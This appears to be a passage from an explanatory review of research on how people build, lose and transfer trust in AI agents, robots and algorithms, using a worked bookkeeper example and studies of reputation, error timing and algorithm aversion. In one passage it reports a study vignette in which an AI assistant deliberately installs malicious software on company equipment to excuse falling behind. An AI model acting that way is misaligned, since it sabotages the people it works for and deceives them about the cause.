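A person can also see an outcome clearly, know that the agent caused it, and still discount it because it contradicts what she has heard. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues studied how this happens in *Instructional Control of Reinforcement Learning* (2009), an experiment on learning from reward that involved no AI. Participants repeatedly chose between symbols that had different probabilities of reward. The researchers had falsely told them that a particular symbol was the best or the worst. Participants kept choosing in line with this instruction even though their experience contradicted it.

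Reputation may survive experience because participants start with a strong prior belief, which takes many outcomes to overcome even if they count each one fully. The instruction may also lead them to give more weight to outcomes that agree with it than to outcomes that contradict it.

These look the same over a short period. The table uses the same two people as before, one who heard that an agent is right 90% of the time and one who heard 30%, when it is actually right half the time. In the first row, both have a prior weight of 20 and count every outcome fully. In the second, both have a prior weight of 2 but count an outcome as half if it goes against what they heard, which is a failure for the person who heard 90% and a success for the person who heard 30%.

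| Gap between their beliefs | After 10 outcomes | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy prior | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Distorted weighting | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Enough experience eventually corrects a strong initial belief about an agent. But if two people with different initial beliefs weigh the evidence in a distorted way, each treating every new outcome as slightly better support for their own view than it is, they will keep disagreeing however long they watch the agent.

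Doll and colleagues fitted several learning models to their participants' choices. In the best-fitting model, people gave more weight to outcomes that agreed with the instruction and less to those that didn't, which the researchers call a confirmation bias. It is uncertain whether people treat an AI teammate's reputation the same way. Yin and colleagues gave feedback only once, so their results fit either explanation. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study provides some evidence against distortion. If the people told that the aid was 90% reliable had given each failure half the weight of a success, their estimates would have settled at about 86%, but they fell to around the true 75% after a day.

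Doll and colleagues also considered that people might learn the true payoffs but still follow the instruction when choosing. Their model fits favoured the explanation that the instruction distorts learning, but outside the laboratory people have many reasons to follow an agent they have learned to doubt.

### Following a robot that has just failed

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and half of them saw it do this badly. Minutes later, the researchers staged a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. The robot directed participants to an exit other than the door they had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

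The robot's failure was hard to miss, and the people who saw it had no one else to blame, but they had seen only one failure. If someone expects a robot to be right 90% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as 4 observed outcomes, one failure lowers the expected accuracy to 72%. In a smoky building, they might still reasonably prefer the robot's directions to their own guess.

She may also have thought that the failure was weak evidence of how the robot would perform in an emergency. A robot designed to lead people out of a fire could be good at that and bad at finding meeting rooms. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would then have high functional specificity, even if she was wrong about what the robot could do.

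Or perhaps participants trusted the university more than the robot. They may have assumed that nobody would put a dangerous robot in charge of an evacuation, or suspected that the fire was part of the experiment. Following the robot would then be weak evidence of how reliable they thought it was.

Time pressure might have made participants feel they had no alternative, although they could have gone back the way they came. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had entered. This makes it harder to argue that they simply thought the robot's route was better. Confusion, or faith in the people running the experiment, could explain the result at least as well as trust in the robot.

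Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so their behaviour can't show whether its earlier failure lowered their trust. People who had seen it fail may have trusted it much less, but still enough to follow it. A human guide or an ordinary exit sign pointing the same way would make a useful comparison, because people might follow any clear direction when an alarm is ringing.

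## How errors, their timing and changing reliability move trust

A bookkeeper can trust two AI agents differently even if each gets eight invoices in ten right. The Beta-Bernoulli model doesn't allow this if she starts with the same belief about both, because it uses only the total numbers of successes and failures. People may depart from the model in several ways. A failure may lower trust by more than a success raises it. The first few outcomes may create an impression that later ones hardly change, or the latest outcomes may outweigh the earlier ones. An error on an easy invoice may also lower trust more than an error on a hard one.

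Some of these patterns also appear in people who update their beliefs perfectly, so researchers can easily mistake ordinary learning for a bias.

### Failures weigh more than successes

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 licensed pharmacists check whether the pills in a bottle matched a prescription. An AI system helped with 200 of the checks. It normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, but Kim and colleagues chose the images so that it was right only about 79% of the time. After each check, pharmacists learned whether the AI had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. Their ratings changed by an average of 2.98 points after a correct output and 15.80 points after an incorrect one, 5.3 times as much.

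Most of the pharmacists' ratio can be explained without a bias. In the basic model, a belief of 79% falls 3.8 times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. The pharmacists' ratio is about 1.4 times that, and the difference would reflect the extra weight they gave to failures.

Even that estimate is uncertain. If 79 correct outputs each raised trust by 2.98 points and 21 errors each lowered it by 15.80, a pharmacist would lose 96 points on a 100-point scale. The averages probably include some changes in the unexpected direction, and Kim and colleagues excluded unusually large changes, which may have included recoveries after an error. The experiment supports the claim that failures move trust more than successes do, but it only roughly indicates how much of the difference is a bias.

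### Abandoning a better forecaster

Extra sensitivity to failure does the most harm when it makes people give up an agent that performs better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how business-school students would rank among their classmates. They read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts.

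One group of participants then saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, along with the students' true ranks. A second group made their own forecasts and saw how accurate those were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's true rank.

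Using the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet participants who had seen the model perform, including those who had seen it beat them, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The result held when participants chose between the model and another participant, and when they forecast how US states ranked for airline passengers, a task on which the model's errors were about half as large as theirs.

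In the first study, seeing errors lowered people's confidence in the model but not in their own forecasts, even though their own errors were larger. Confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged about 2.6 whether or not they had seen their results.

Some of this loss of confidence was justified. The model was wrong by 23 percentiles on average, and fewer than one in five of its forecasts were close enough to earn the dollar. Someone who had only read about thoughtful analysts probably expected better. The participants' mistake was to choose an even worse forecaster. Those who saw only the model's results could not have known this, and of the 90 who saw both sets of results in the first study, only 61 saw the model do better.

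The results are also less consistent for people who saw the model win than they are overall. In the first airline study, these people did not choose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform (p = 0.11), but a replication with 1,036 people found a significant difference.

Dietvorst and colleagues named this behaviour "algorithm aversion". The term can misleadingly suggest a general dislike of algorithms, since participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes attitudes to algorithms as dependent on context, with some studies finding aversion and others a preference.

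People's choices also depended on how confident they were in their own forecasts. In the second study, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the other participants had. They were no more confident in the model than the others were, but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67) and chose the model less often. So changing how people are paid can change how much they rely on a model, even when the model and its errors stay the same.

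Participants also had to accept either all of the model's forecasts or none. In three further studies, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The original finding may therefore apply less to AI teammates, whose work people can often correct. People may also avoid algorithms because they doubt that algorithms can learn from their mistakes, an explanation that *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) takes from Berger and colleagues. If so, they might forgive an agent that stops making an error once someone points it out.

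### Errors on easy and hard cases

People in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment thought a classifier was less accurate when its errors were on easy sentences, partly because those errors are easier to see. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work by Dzindolet and by Madhavan that also found failures on easy tasks do more damage to trust and reliance.

Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that pharmacists lose less trust in an AI over an error they also made. Every pharmacist learned about every error. In one condition, the AI stepped in only when it disagreed with the pharmacist. Trust fell by 18.1 points when the AI wrongly objected to a bottle that the pharmacist had correctly accepted, but by only 10.8 points when both wrongly rejected a correct bottle. The pharmacists may have excused an error they had made themselves, or realised that the case was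 hard. But there were only 22 of these shared errors, and Kim and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because it depended on the pharmacists' own answers.

People can have a good reason to penalise errors on easy cases. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks her agent is either strong or weak, with these invented error rates:

| | Error on an easy invoice | Error on a hard invoice |
|---|---|---|
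| Strong agent | 1% | 20% |
| Weak agent | 15% | 30% |

The weak agent is 15 times as likely as the strong one to make an error on an easy invoice, but only 1.5 times as likely to make one on a hard invoice. A person should therefore lower their opinion of an agent much more after an error on an easy invoice.

This reasoning assumes that what is easy for her is also easy for a good agent. But an AI agent might misread a smudged total that any person could read and still handle complicated foreign invoices well. She would then learn little from its error on the easy invoice about how well it handles the foreign ones.

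### Early and late errors

An early error changes a person's belief more than a late one, even if she follows Bayes' rule, because she has less other evidence at that point. Suppose the bookkeeper expects 80% accuracy and gives that belief the weight of 4 invoices. If the agent gets the first invoice wrong, her belief drops by 16 points, to 64%. If it gets eight right first, the same error lowers her belief by only 7 points, from 93% to 86%. But after all nine invoices, she believes the agent is 86% accurate whether the error came first or last.

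Kim and colleagues found that each further error moved trust about 0.4 points less than the one before, so by this estimate the twentieth error moved it about 8 points less than the first. This alone doesn't show that early outcomes have more influence on the final level of trust.

The order does matter under the delta rule, which favours recent outcomes. If the bookkeeper starts at 80% and moves a fifth of the way towards each outcome, she ends at 92% when two errors come before eight successes, and at 62% when the errors come after.

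Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found the opposite order effect, but only in people who knew the subject. About half of their 111 participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the rest knew little about entomology. They all reviewed the names that a simulated classifier had given to 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods. The classifier got 19 right and 21 wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and half saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

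Among the people with training, those who saw the correct names first had higher average trust over the eight ratings. But the average would differ even if the order had no lasting effect. Someone who rated their trust as the share of correct names so far would average about 80% if the correct names came first and 17% if the wrong ones did, and would end at 47.5% either way.

Participants' answers at the end are better evidence. Trained participants who had seen the correct names first gave higher estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy. The effect of order on a final trust questionnaire narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

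People who started with the correct names also seem to have adjusted their trust more. Of the 28 in this group, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen. Only 8 of the 27 who started with the wrong names wrote that theirs had risen, and 11 said they did not trust the system at all. One noticed the improvement but thought the earlier mistakes too serious to forgive. The classifier was wrong more than half the time, so their continued distrust may have been better calibrated than a recovery in trust.

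The order made no significant difference to untrained participants. They trusted the classifier more than the trained participants did and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues did not tell people which names were correct, so many of the untrained participants probably missed the errors, and early errors they missed could not give them a bad impression of the classifier.

Trust recovered better in the experiment in *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021). In three sessions within a week, 201 people searched for housing that met a list of requirements and could ask an intelligent system for a recommendation. Whether the system's advice was accurate in a given session depended on the participant's group. Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that first impressions were highly influential. But trust recovered and even improved significantly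 when accurate sessions followed an inaccurate first one.

These participants could check a recommended house against the requirements, so they had clear evidence that the system was now right. The gap between sessions may also have helped, because people might assume that someone had fixed the system. In the insect experiment, the untrained participants could not check the names, and the trained ones had no break that might suggest a repair.

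### When researchers ask about trust

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, argue that the timing of trust measurement can make the order of failures appear to matter. They describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. One measured trust after the interaction and found that late failures damaged it more. The other added up changes in trust during the interaction and found that early failures were more damaging.

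Both results could occur even if people reacted the same way to early and late failures. People who have just seen a late failure answer the final questionnaire before their trust has recovered. Ratings summed over the interaction include the period of low trust after an early failure, but they miss most of that period after a late failure because the experiment ends first.

Ebinger and colleagues compared each person's trust just before and just after a failure. Their 40 participants watched videos in a driving simulator while a system steered and maintained the car's speed. In one of the 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. The failure lowered trust by an average of 31% when it came early and 35% when it came late, but the difference was not significant.

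With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from early failures doing about 12 percentage points more damage to late failures doing 19 points more. The early failures also came later than the name suggests, because everyone had already completed two drives. Ebinger and colleagues told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, but the previous half hour of experience may still have influenced them.

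In the early-failure group, trust dropped at once and rose again over several ratings. Drivers quickly began watching the road more after the failure, but returned to their earlier level just as quickly.

### Reliability that changes

The experiments on order kept the total number of errors fixed and varied when they occurred. Other experiments have changed an aid's reliability gradually to see whether trust changes with it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colors split 51 to 49. For each of 300 images, participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points every 50 images for half of the 80 people in the analysis, and fell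 from 100% to 50% for the other half.

Participants did not learn which answers were right. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over time. Holland and colleagues measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. They estimated that it rose by about 2 percentage points per step in one group and fell by about 3 in the other. These changes were small and neither was significant alone, but the difference in direction between the groups was significant.

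People might have noticed that the aid agreed with their own answers more often when it was reliable. But they could have switched to its answer more often without learning anything about it. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone. When she and the aid disagree, she switches in 60% of the cases where she is wrong, because she tends to be less sure then, and in 40% of those where she is right. When the aid is 50% reliable, she is wrong in 30% of the disagreements, so she switches in 46% of them. When the aid is 100% reliable, she is wrong in every disagreement and switches in 60%. Her dependence rises by 14 percentage points even though her opinion of the aid and her way of deciding haven't changed. Holland and colleagues estimated a change of about that size over the whole experiment.

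People's trust in an aid may not follow its reliability even when feedback shows them its errors. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the design with 80 people and told them the correct answer after every image. Participants now answered only once, after seeing the recommendation. Those who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout the study. But trust did not change significantly in either group, although one aid ended up perfect and the other no better than chance.

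The results are easiest to compare next to those of an earlier experiment with the same changes in reliability, by Rittenberg and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues describe:

| Experiment | Feedback | Self-reported trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | None | Fell in both groups | Accuracy followed reliability |
| Holland and colleagues | None | Similar in both groups, with no significant change | Dependence and final accuracy followed reliability |
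| Holland and Neyedli | After every image | Higher in the group that started at 100%, with no significant change | Accuracy followed reliability |

Trust did not rise as reliability rose in any of the three studies. Holland and Neyedli write that earlier research had also found a lasting effect of initial reliability on trust, but the 2024 study did not, and Holland and Neyedli's own evidence may be weaker than it looks. They report F(1,452) = 28.1 for the difference between the groups, but a comparison of 80 people would normally have 78 error degrees of freedom, as in the 2024 study, rather than 452. They may have counted each person's six blocks as nearly independent observations. If the blocks added no independent information, F would be about 4.7 (p ≈ 0.03). They also took no trust rating before the first image, so some of the difference in trust could have existed from the start.

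The constant trust is puzzling, because the overall change from 100% to 50% should be obvious with feedback. A single step would be harder to notice, since an aid that drops from 80% to 70% gets on average only 5 fewer right out of 50. Participants may have formed an opinion in the first block and stopped paying attention to the aid, which is Holland and Neyedli's explanation. Or they may have got tired of moving the slider, since they rated their trust 30 times.

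Holland and Neyedli also found that people's accuracy followed the aid's reliability, and more strongly in the group that started with the reliable aid. This can happen without people adjusting their reliance. Someone who always follows the aid on 60% of images and is right on 70% of the rest will get 58% right with a 50% accurate aid and 88% right with a perfect one. The stronger relationship in the reliable-start group suggests that those people followed the aid more often, including after it had become useless.

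The drivers' trust, by contrast, changed quickly in response to the car's behaviour. A swerve into another lane is sudden and visible, and Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust ten seconds after it ended. The aid in the colour task got worse by a few errors in every 50 images, and a mistake had very little consequence for participants.

Drivers also responded to risk. Their trust averaged 5.72 out of 7 on a sunny drive and 3.77 on a drive in heavy rain, when half their promised payment supposedly depended on how well they drove. On the risky drive they took over the controls 3.3 times on average, compared with 1.3 on the sunny one, and spent 27% of the time on the video, compared with 42%. But the car also drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times on the risky drive. Drivers could reasonably have taken this as poor performance, so the drop in trust can't all be attributed to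 risk. Reliance fell along with trust, unlike in the 2024 colour experiment, where trust stayed level while dependence changed.

### Do high expectations make errors more damaging?

Researchers often explain people's strong reactions to machines' errors with the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines will perform almost perfectly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) similarly links algorithm aversion to a desire for perfect predictions. This suggests that praising an agent is risky, because its first errors will then damage trust more.

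A simpler explanation is that higher trust has further to fall. In the basic model, a failure lowers all beliefs of the same weight by the same proportion. If the initial belief counts as much as 9 observed outcomes, one failure takes a person who expected 90% accuracy down to 81% and a person who expected 50% down to 45%. The first loses 9 points and the second loses 5, but both lose a tenth of their initial estimate, and the first still expects higher accuracy. Ebinger and colleagues measured proportional changes in trust for this reason.

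The same problem affects an X-ray experiment by Pop and colleagues, described in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. People with high expectations of an aid were more sensitive to changes in its reliability. If this means they lost more points when the aid got worse, both explanations predict the result.

Evidence for the schema therefore has to show either that trust falls by a larger proportion or that people with high expectations end up with less trust than people with low ones. Dietvorst and colleagues' confidence ratings show a larger proportional loss for the model. In the first study, confidence in the model, measured from the bottom of the scale, was 26% lower among those who had seen it perform, compared with 5% for people's own forecasts. When the human forecaster was another participant, the figures were 19% for the model and 9% for the human.

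A weaker prior belief about the model can explain those differences, though a higher starting point can't. People have seen others make guesses all their lives and had only just heard of this model, so they had good reason to change their minds about it faster than about other people, even if they didn't expect it to be perfect.

In two experiments, people with high expectations ended up with less trust than people with low expectations. After the feeding robot in the safari experiment failed, people who had read good reviews trusted it less than people who had read bad ones. Participants in Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage task thought an "expert" machine that was right 70% of the time was less reliable than an equally accurate "novice". This pattern could also arise if people with high expectations held their initial beliefs less firmly, but a higher starting point alone could not produce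 it.

Stated accuracy has not had this effect. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid that was actually 75% reliable was either 90% or 60% reliable. Those told 90% lowered their estimates to about 75%, while those told 60% kept underestimating it. In Yin and colleagues' third experiment, people who had read a higher accuracy figure still followed the model more than those who had read a lower one, even after it scored only 55%.

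Trust in an agent with a good reputation usually has further to fall, but it only sometimes ends up lower than trust in an agent with a bad reputation. Whether it does may depend on how the reputation is described. People told that an agent is "right 90% of the time" can expect one error in ten, while people told that it is an "expert" hear nothing about errors. An experimenter could test this by describing the same agent both ways, keeping initial trust equal, and then having it fail.

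The agent's actual reliability may have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues point out that errors might be more surprising if the pill system performed at its normal accuracy of 98.5%. In the basic model, if a person believed the system was that accurate, a failure would lower that belief about 66 times as much as a success would raise it.

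## How trust carries over between tasks, agents and teammates

The praise the bookkeeper heard before she started came from a colleague who had watched the agent assign invoices. What he observed became part of the agent's reputation. She has now seen the agent assign eight invoices correctly and two incorrectly, and she can pass on her own opinion to the next new employee. Her experience can also affect what she expects of the agent on other work, of a different agent, or of a new version of the same one.

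Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, describe this process for teams of people and robots, though without experimental data. Teammates learn what an agent has done by watching it or from someone else's report, and this history becomes its reputation. Hunt and colleagues also want each action judged in its context. A robot that puts its own task first does no harm if nobody needs its help, but this should count against it if a teammate does. Reports often leave this context out, so the new employee who hears "It got two wrong out of ten" doesn't learn that both invoices were unusual.

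### How a teammate's rating changes trust

The trust inference and propagation (TIP) model of Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) extends Guo and Yang's model of trust from one person and one robot to teams with several of each. It separates direct experience, which a person gets by working with a robot, from indirect experience, which she gets from a teammate who has worked with it.

As in the earlier model, each person has a positive total a and a negative total b for each robot, and her predicted trust is a/(a+b). After a session with the robot, the totals become

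new a = a + s × p

new b = b + f × (1 − p)

where p is the share of the session's decisions that the robot got right, and s and f are the weights she gives to success and failure.

If a teammate worked with the robot instead, he tells her how much he trusts it, from 0 to 1. She compares his rating with her own latest rating. If his is higher, only her positive total changes:

new a = a + s′ × (her trust in him) × (his rating − her rating)

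If his is lower, only her negative total changes:

new b = b + f′ × (her trust in him) × (her rating − his rating)

The weights s′ and f′ set how strongly she responds to good and bad reports. A report has more effect when it is further from her own opinion and when she trusts the person giving it.

Suppose the praise the bookkeeper heard gives her a starting positive total of 8 and a negative total of 1, and her weights are s = 5 and f = 10. The agent gets eight of her first ten invoices right, which adds 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the positive total and 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the negative one. The next day a colleague uses the agent and rates it 0.5, which is 0.3 below her own rating of 0.8. Her trust in him is 0.8 and f′ is 10, so she adds 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to the negative total.

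| | Positive total | Negative total | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the praise | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| After her own ten invoices | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| After her colleague's rating | 12 | 5.4 | 0.69 |

If she trusted her colleague only half as much, she would end at 0.74.

In this model, a colleague's rating has no effect if it matches her own. This wastes information if he has checked different invoices, because his agreement should make her more certain and her trust harder to shift later. But it helps when team members keep exchanging opinions. If he has no experience of the agent and repeats the rating of 0.8 she told him last week, she won't mistake her own opinion for new evidence.

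A single number also doesn't show how much of the agent's work the colleague has seen. His 0.5 could come from two invoices or two hundred, and the model gives both the same weight if she trusts him the same amount in each case. If he told her instead that the agent got five out of ten right, she could count those invoices almost as if she had checked them herself.

Guo and colleagues assume that teammates report their trust truthfully, but a colleague who persuaded the firm to buy the agent might not. If the bookkeeper suspects this, she trusts him less and gives his report less weight, but the report still shifts her trust in the agent in the direction he wants.

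### The experiment with two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people, who searched for threats with two simulated drones. In each of 15 sessions, participants had three seconds at each of ten locations to decide whether any of four camera views showed a threat. A drone highlighted the threats it detected. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Each member of a pair got one drone at random each session, so they usually worked with both over the course of the experiment.

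After a session, participants saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made. They rated their trust in that drone and sent the rating to their teammate. Then they rated both the other drone, which the teammate had just used, and the teammate.

The model's typical error was 0.057 for the 90% drone and 0.082 for the 60% drone, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Guo and colleagues removed indirect experience by setting s′ and f′ to zero, the errors rose to 0.085 and 0.107. Including teammates' ratings reduced the error by about a third for the 90% drone and about a quarter for the 60% drone.

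These figures measure how well the model fits the ratings, which is easier than predicting them. Guo and colleagues chose six numbers for each person and drone to match 16 ratings, then calculated the error on the same 16 ratings. The version without indirect experience had only four numbers to adjust, and two extra numbers usually improve the fit a little even if they mean nothing. Guo and Yang's earlier test was harder because their model had to predict most of a person's ratings in advance.

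The simpler version was also a weak comparison because it can't change a person's trust in a drone during sessions when only the teammate used it, which was about half of them. In those sessions, participants read their teammate's rating and then had to give a new one of their own, so any change they made counted as an error for the simpler version. The result is good evidence that people respond to a teammate's report, but it doesn't show that they give more weight to reports from teammates they trust, as the equations describe. Guo and colleagues did not test a rule that moves everyone's rating a fixed fraction of the way towards the teammate's, which might fit just as well.

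The study had only 30 participants, with an average age of 25, so the size of the improvement could be quite different in other teams. The two members of each pair also influenced each other, so their results aren't independent. But the improvement was consistent enough to remain statistically significant even if each pair is counted as one person.

### A new teammate after a good or bad one

People can also carry over their own experience from one agent to the next. Hafızoğlu and Sen tested this with 200 people who played the Game of Trust, in which a person and an agent share a task without coordinating. For the first game, 98 of them had a trustworthy partner that did at least half of every task. The other 102 had a partner that tended to do less and less, and was more likely to cut back after the person had done more than their share.

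Everyone then played a second game with the same new agent. After one round, people who had first played with the good partner rated their trust in the new agent at 4.33 out of 5, and people who had first played with the bad one rated it at 4.11. This gap, about a third of a standard deviation, narrowed as the game went on. Both groups had already seen the new agent do its half when they gave the first rating, so the gap may have been larger before that.

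Every group had a previous partner before meeting the new agent, so we can't tell whether the good partner raised trust, the bad one lowered it, or both. Hafızoğlu and Sen nevertheless conclude that both happened.

The amount of work people did followed a different pattern, with no significant difference between the groups in the first round. This surprised Hafızoğlu and Sen because people knew least about the new agent then. In the second round, people who had worked with a good partner earlier did 53% of the words, while the others did 59%. In the last round, the figures were 52% and 58%.

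The two groups may have had different expectations that didn't show in the first round, because guarding against a lazy partner took little effort. Many people in both groups did so by doing one extra word out of six. After the agent had done its half, people with good past experience mostly stopped doing extra work, but the others did not. Past experience may therefore have affected how readily people accepted the first sign that the agent would do its share.

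Oddly, the difference in work persisted while the difference in trust faded. The new agent may have caused this. After the first round, it predicted how many words the person would do and did the rest. Someone who cautiously did 8 words out of 14 could find that her partner did only 6, and conclude that she had been right to be careful. An agent that always did exactly half would not have given her this reason to be careful. Because Hafızoğlu and Sen used an agent that adjusted to the person, their experiment can't separate the effect of what people remembered about their old partner from the effect of what they learned about the new one.

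Their caution reduced their earnings. Teams whose human member had previously worked with a bad partner transcribed an average of 3.6 unnecessary words over the game, compared with 1.8 for the other teams, and their human members earned 10.6 units instead of 14.5.

### When one AI's failure counts against others

News about one AI system can make people lose trust in another they have never used. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave 205 people an article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 to 32 hours a week. In one version an algorithm had made the decision, and in the other a person had. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. On a 7-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A study of people with a background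 in technology found a similar gap (5.30 against 4.78).

Nobody in these studies rated an algorithm without first reading about a failure, so participants might have expected algorithms to make more mistakes. In another study, Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling all 502 participants that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77. Different expectations are therefore a less likely explanation, though participants could still have believed that algorithms made a disproportionate share of those errors.

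Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from algorithms than from other people because they see algorithms as more alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and in a statistical analysis this perceived similarity accounted for about 70% of the gap in generalisation. How much participants knew about AI made no significant difference. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which some participants read that the algorithms doing this work had little in common, which Longoni and colleagues report removed the effect.

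*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) also found, in four experiments, that people generalise AI errors more broadly than human ones. It attributes this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. The two explanations are compatible, since people might expect a system that can't learn from its errors to keep making them, and expect similar systems to make the same ones.

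Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralisation because government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different suppliers, so the systems are probably not much alike. But two invoice agents with different names may use the same underlying model. An error by one would then be strong evidence about the other, stronger than one human clerk's error would be about another clerk. If the bookkeeper doesn't know that the agents share a model, she might make the opposite mistake and treat their agreement about an invoice as two independent opinions.

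Moral blame spreads between AI systems too. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), some participants read about an assistant that deliberately put malicious software on company equipment so it could blame the damage for falling behind. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software. Both groups then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

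In the first experiment, with 720 people, the misconduct made participants think worse of chatbot assistants in general when a chatbot was responsible and of human assistants in general when a human was. The two effects did not differ significantly. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged all AIs and all humans:

| Expected immorality, from 1 to 7 | After ordinary behaviour | After misconduct |
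|---|---|---|
| All AIs, when Ezal was an AI | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans, when Ezal was human | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly. Participants' opinions of AIs did worsen more than their opinions of humans after the misconduct, but even then they thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally.

The larger change in views of AIs need not be unfair either, since people have much more experience of humans and should change their minds about them more slowly. Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral views of AI, and that AIs may seem more alike than humans do. If either explanation is right, the effect could shrink as people use more AI systems.

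Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements, and the studies of benefit calculations described above measured expected errors, so neither set of ratings directly shows that people would delegate less to other agents. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed a survey experiment closer to this question, to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people averse to unrelated ones. They propose that a bad experience lowers people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. The extra words people transcribed after a bad partner in the Game of Trust are more direct evidence about behaviour, but both agents in that game did the same task.

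### From one task to another

An agent that does one task well may do another badly, and people have to guess which tasks it will do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a language model's value therefore depends partly on how well people can predict where it will succeed.

In one thought experiment, a model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model also answers every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus. Someone who tries the first may realise it can only do arithmetic. Someone who sees the second solve a multivariable problem will probably assume it can do single-variable calculus too, since that is easier and a person who can do multivariable calculus can usually do both.

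Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The first user delegates only arithmetic and gets 100 right answers out of 100. The second delegates everything and gets 200 out of 300. Her model correctly answers every question the first user's model does, plus 100 more, but only 67% of the answers she receives are right. Compared with the first user, she gets 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

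Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model is right wherever another is, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some way of choosing questions that gives the better model the lower accuracy. The proof doesn't show that people actually choose questions that way, so the researchers collected data on how people generalise.

In a study by Vafa and colleagues, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from two standard benchmarks and covered 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate, so the researchers looked for pairs that would change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

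They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted that people would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer might. As with errors on easy invoices, this is reasonable only if questions that are hard for people are also hard for the model answering them.

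Language models often break this pattern. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out which position one football player held after several players had swapped places, but then failed a nearly identical question. Participants who saw the right answer had raised their estimate of the model's chances on the second question. In another case, the model calculated an economic quantity correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong.

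Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight language models. A model scores higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful of answers that turn out wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When errors counted so heavily that a user should delegate only if she was 99% sure, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest, 0.392. The researchers conclude that people can become overconfident in the most capable models.

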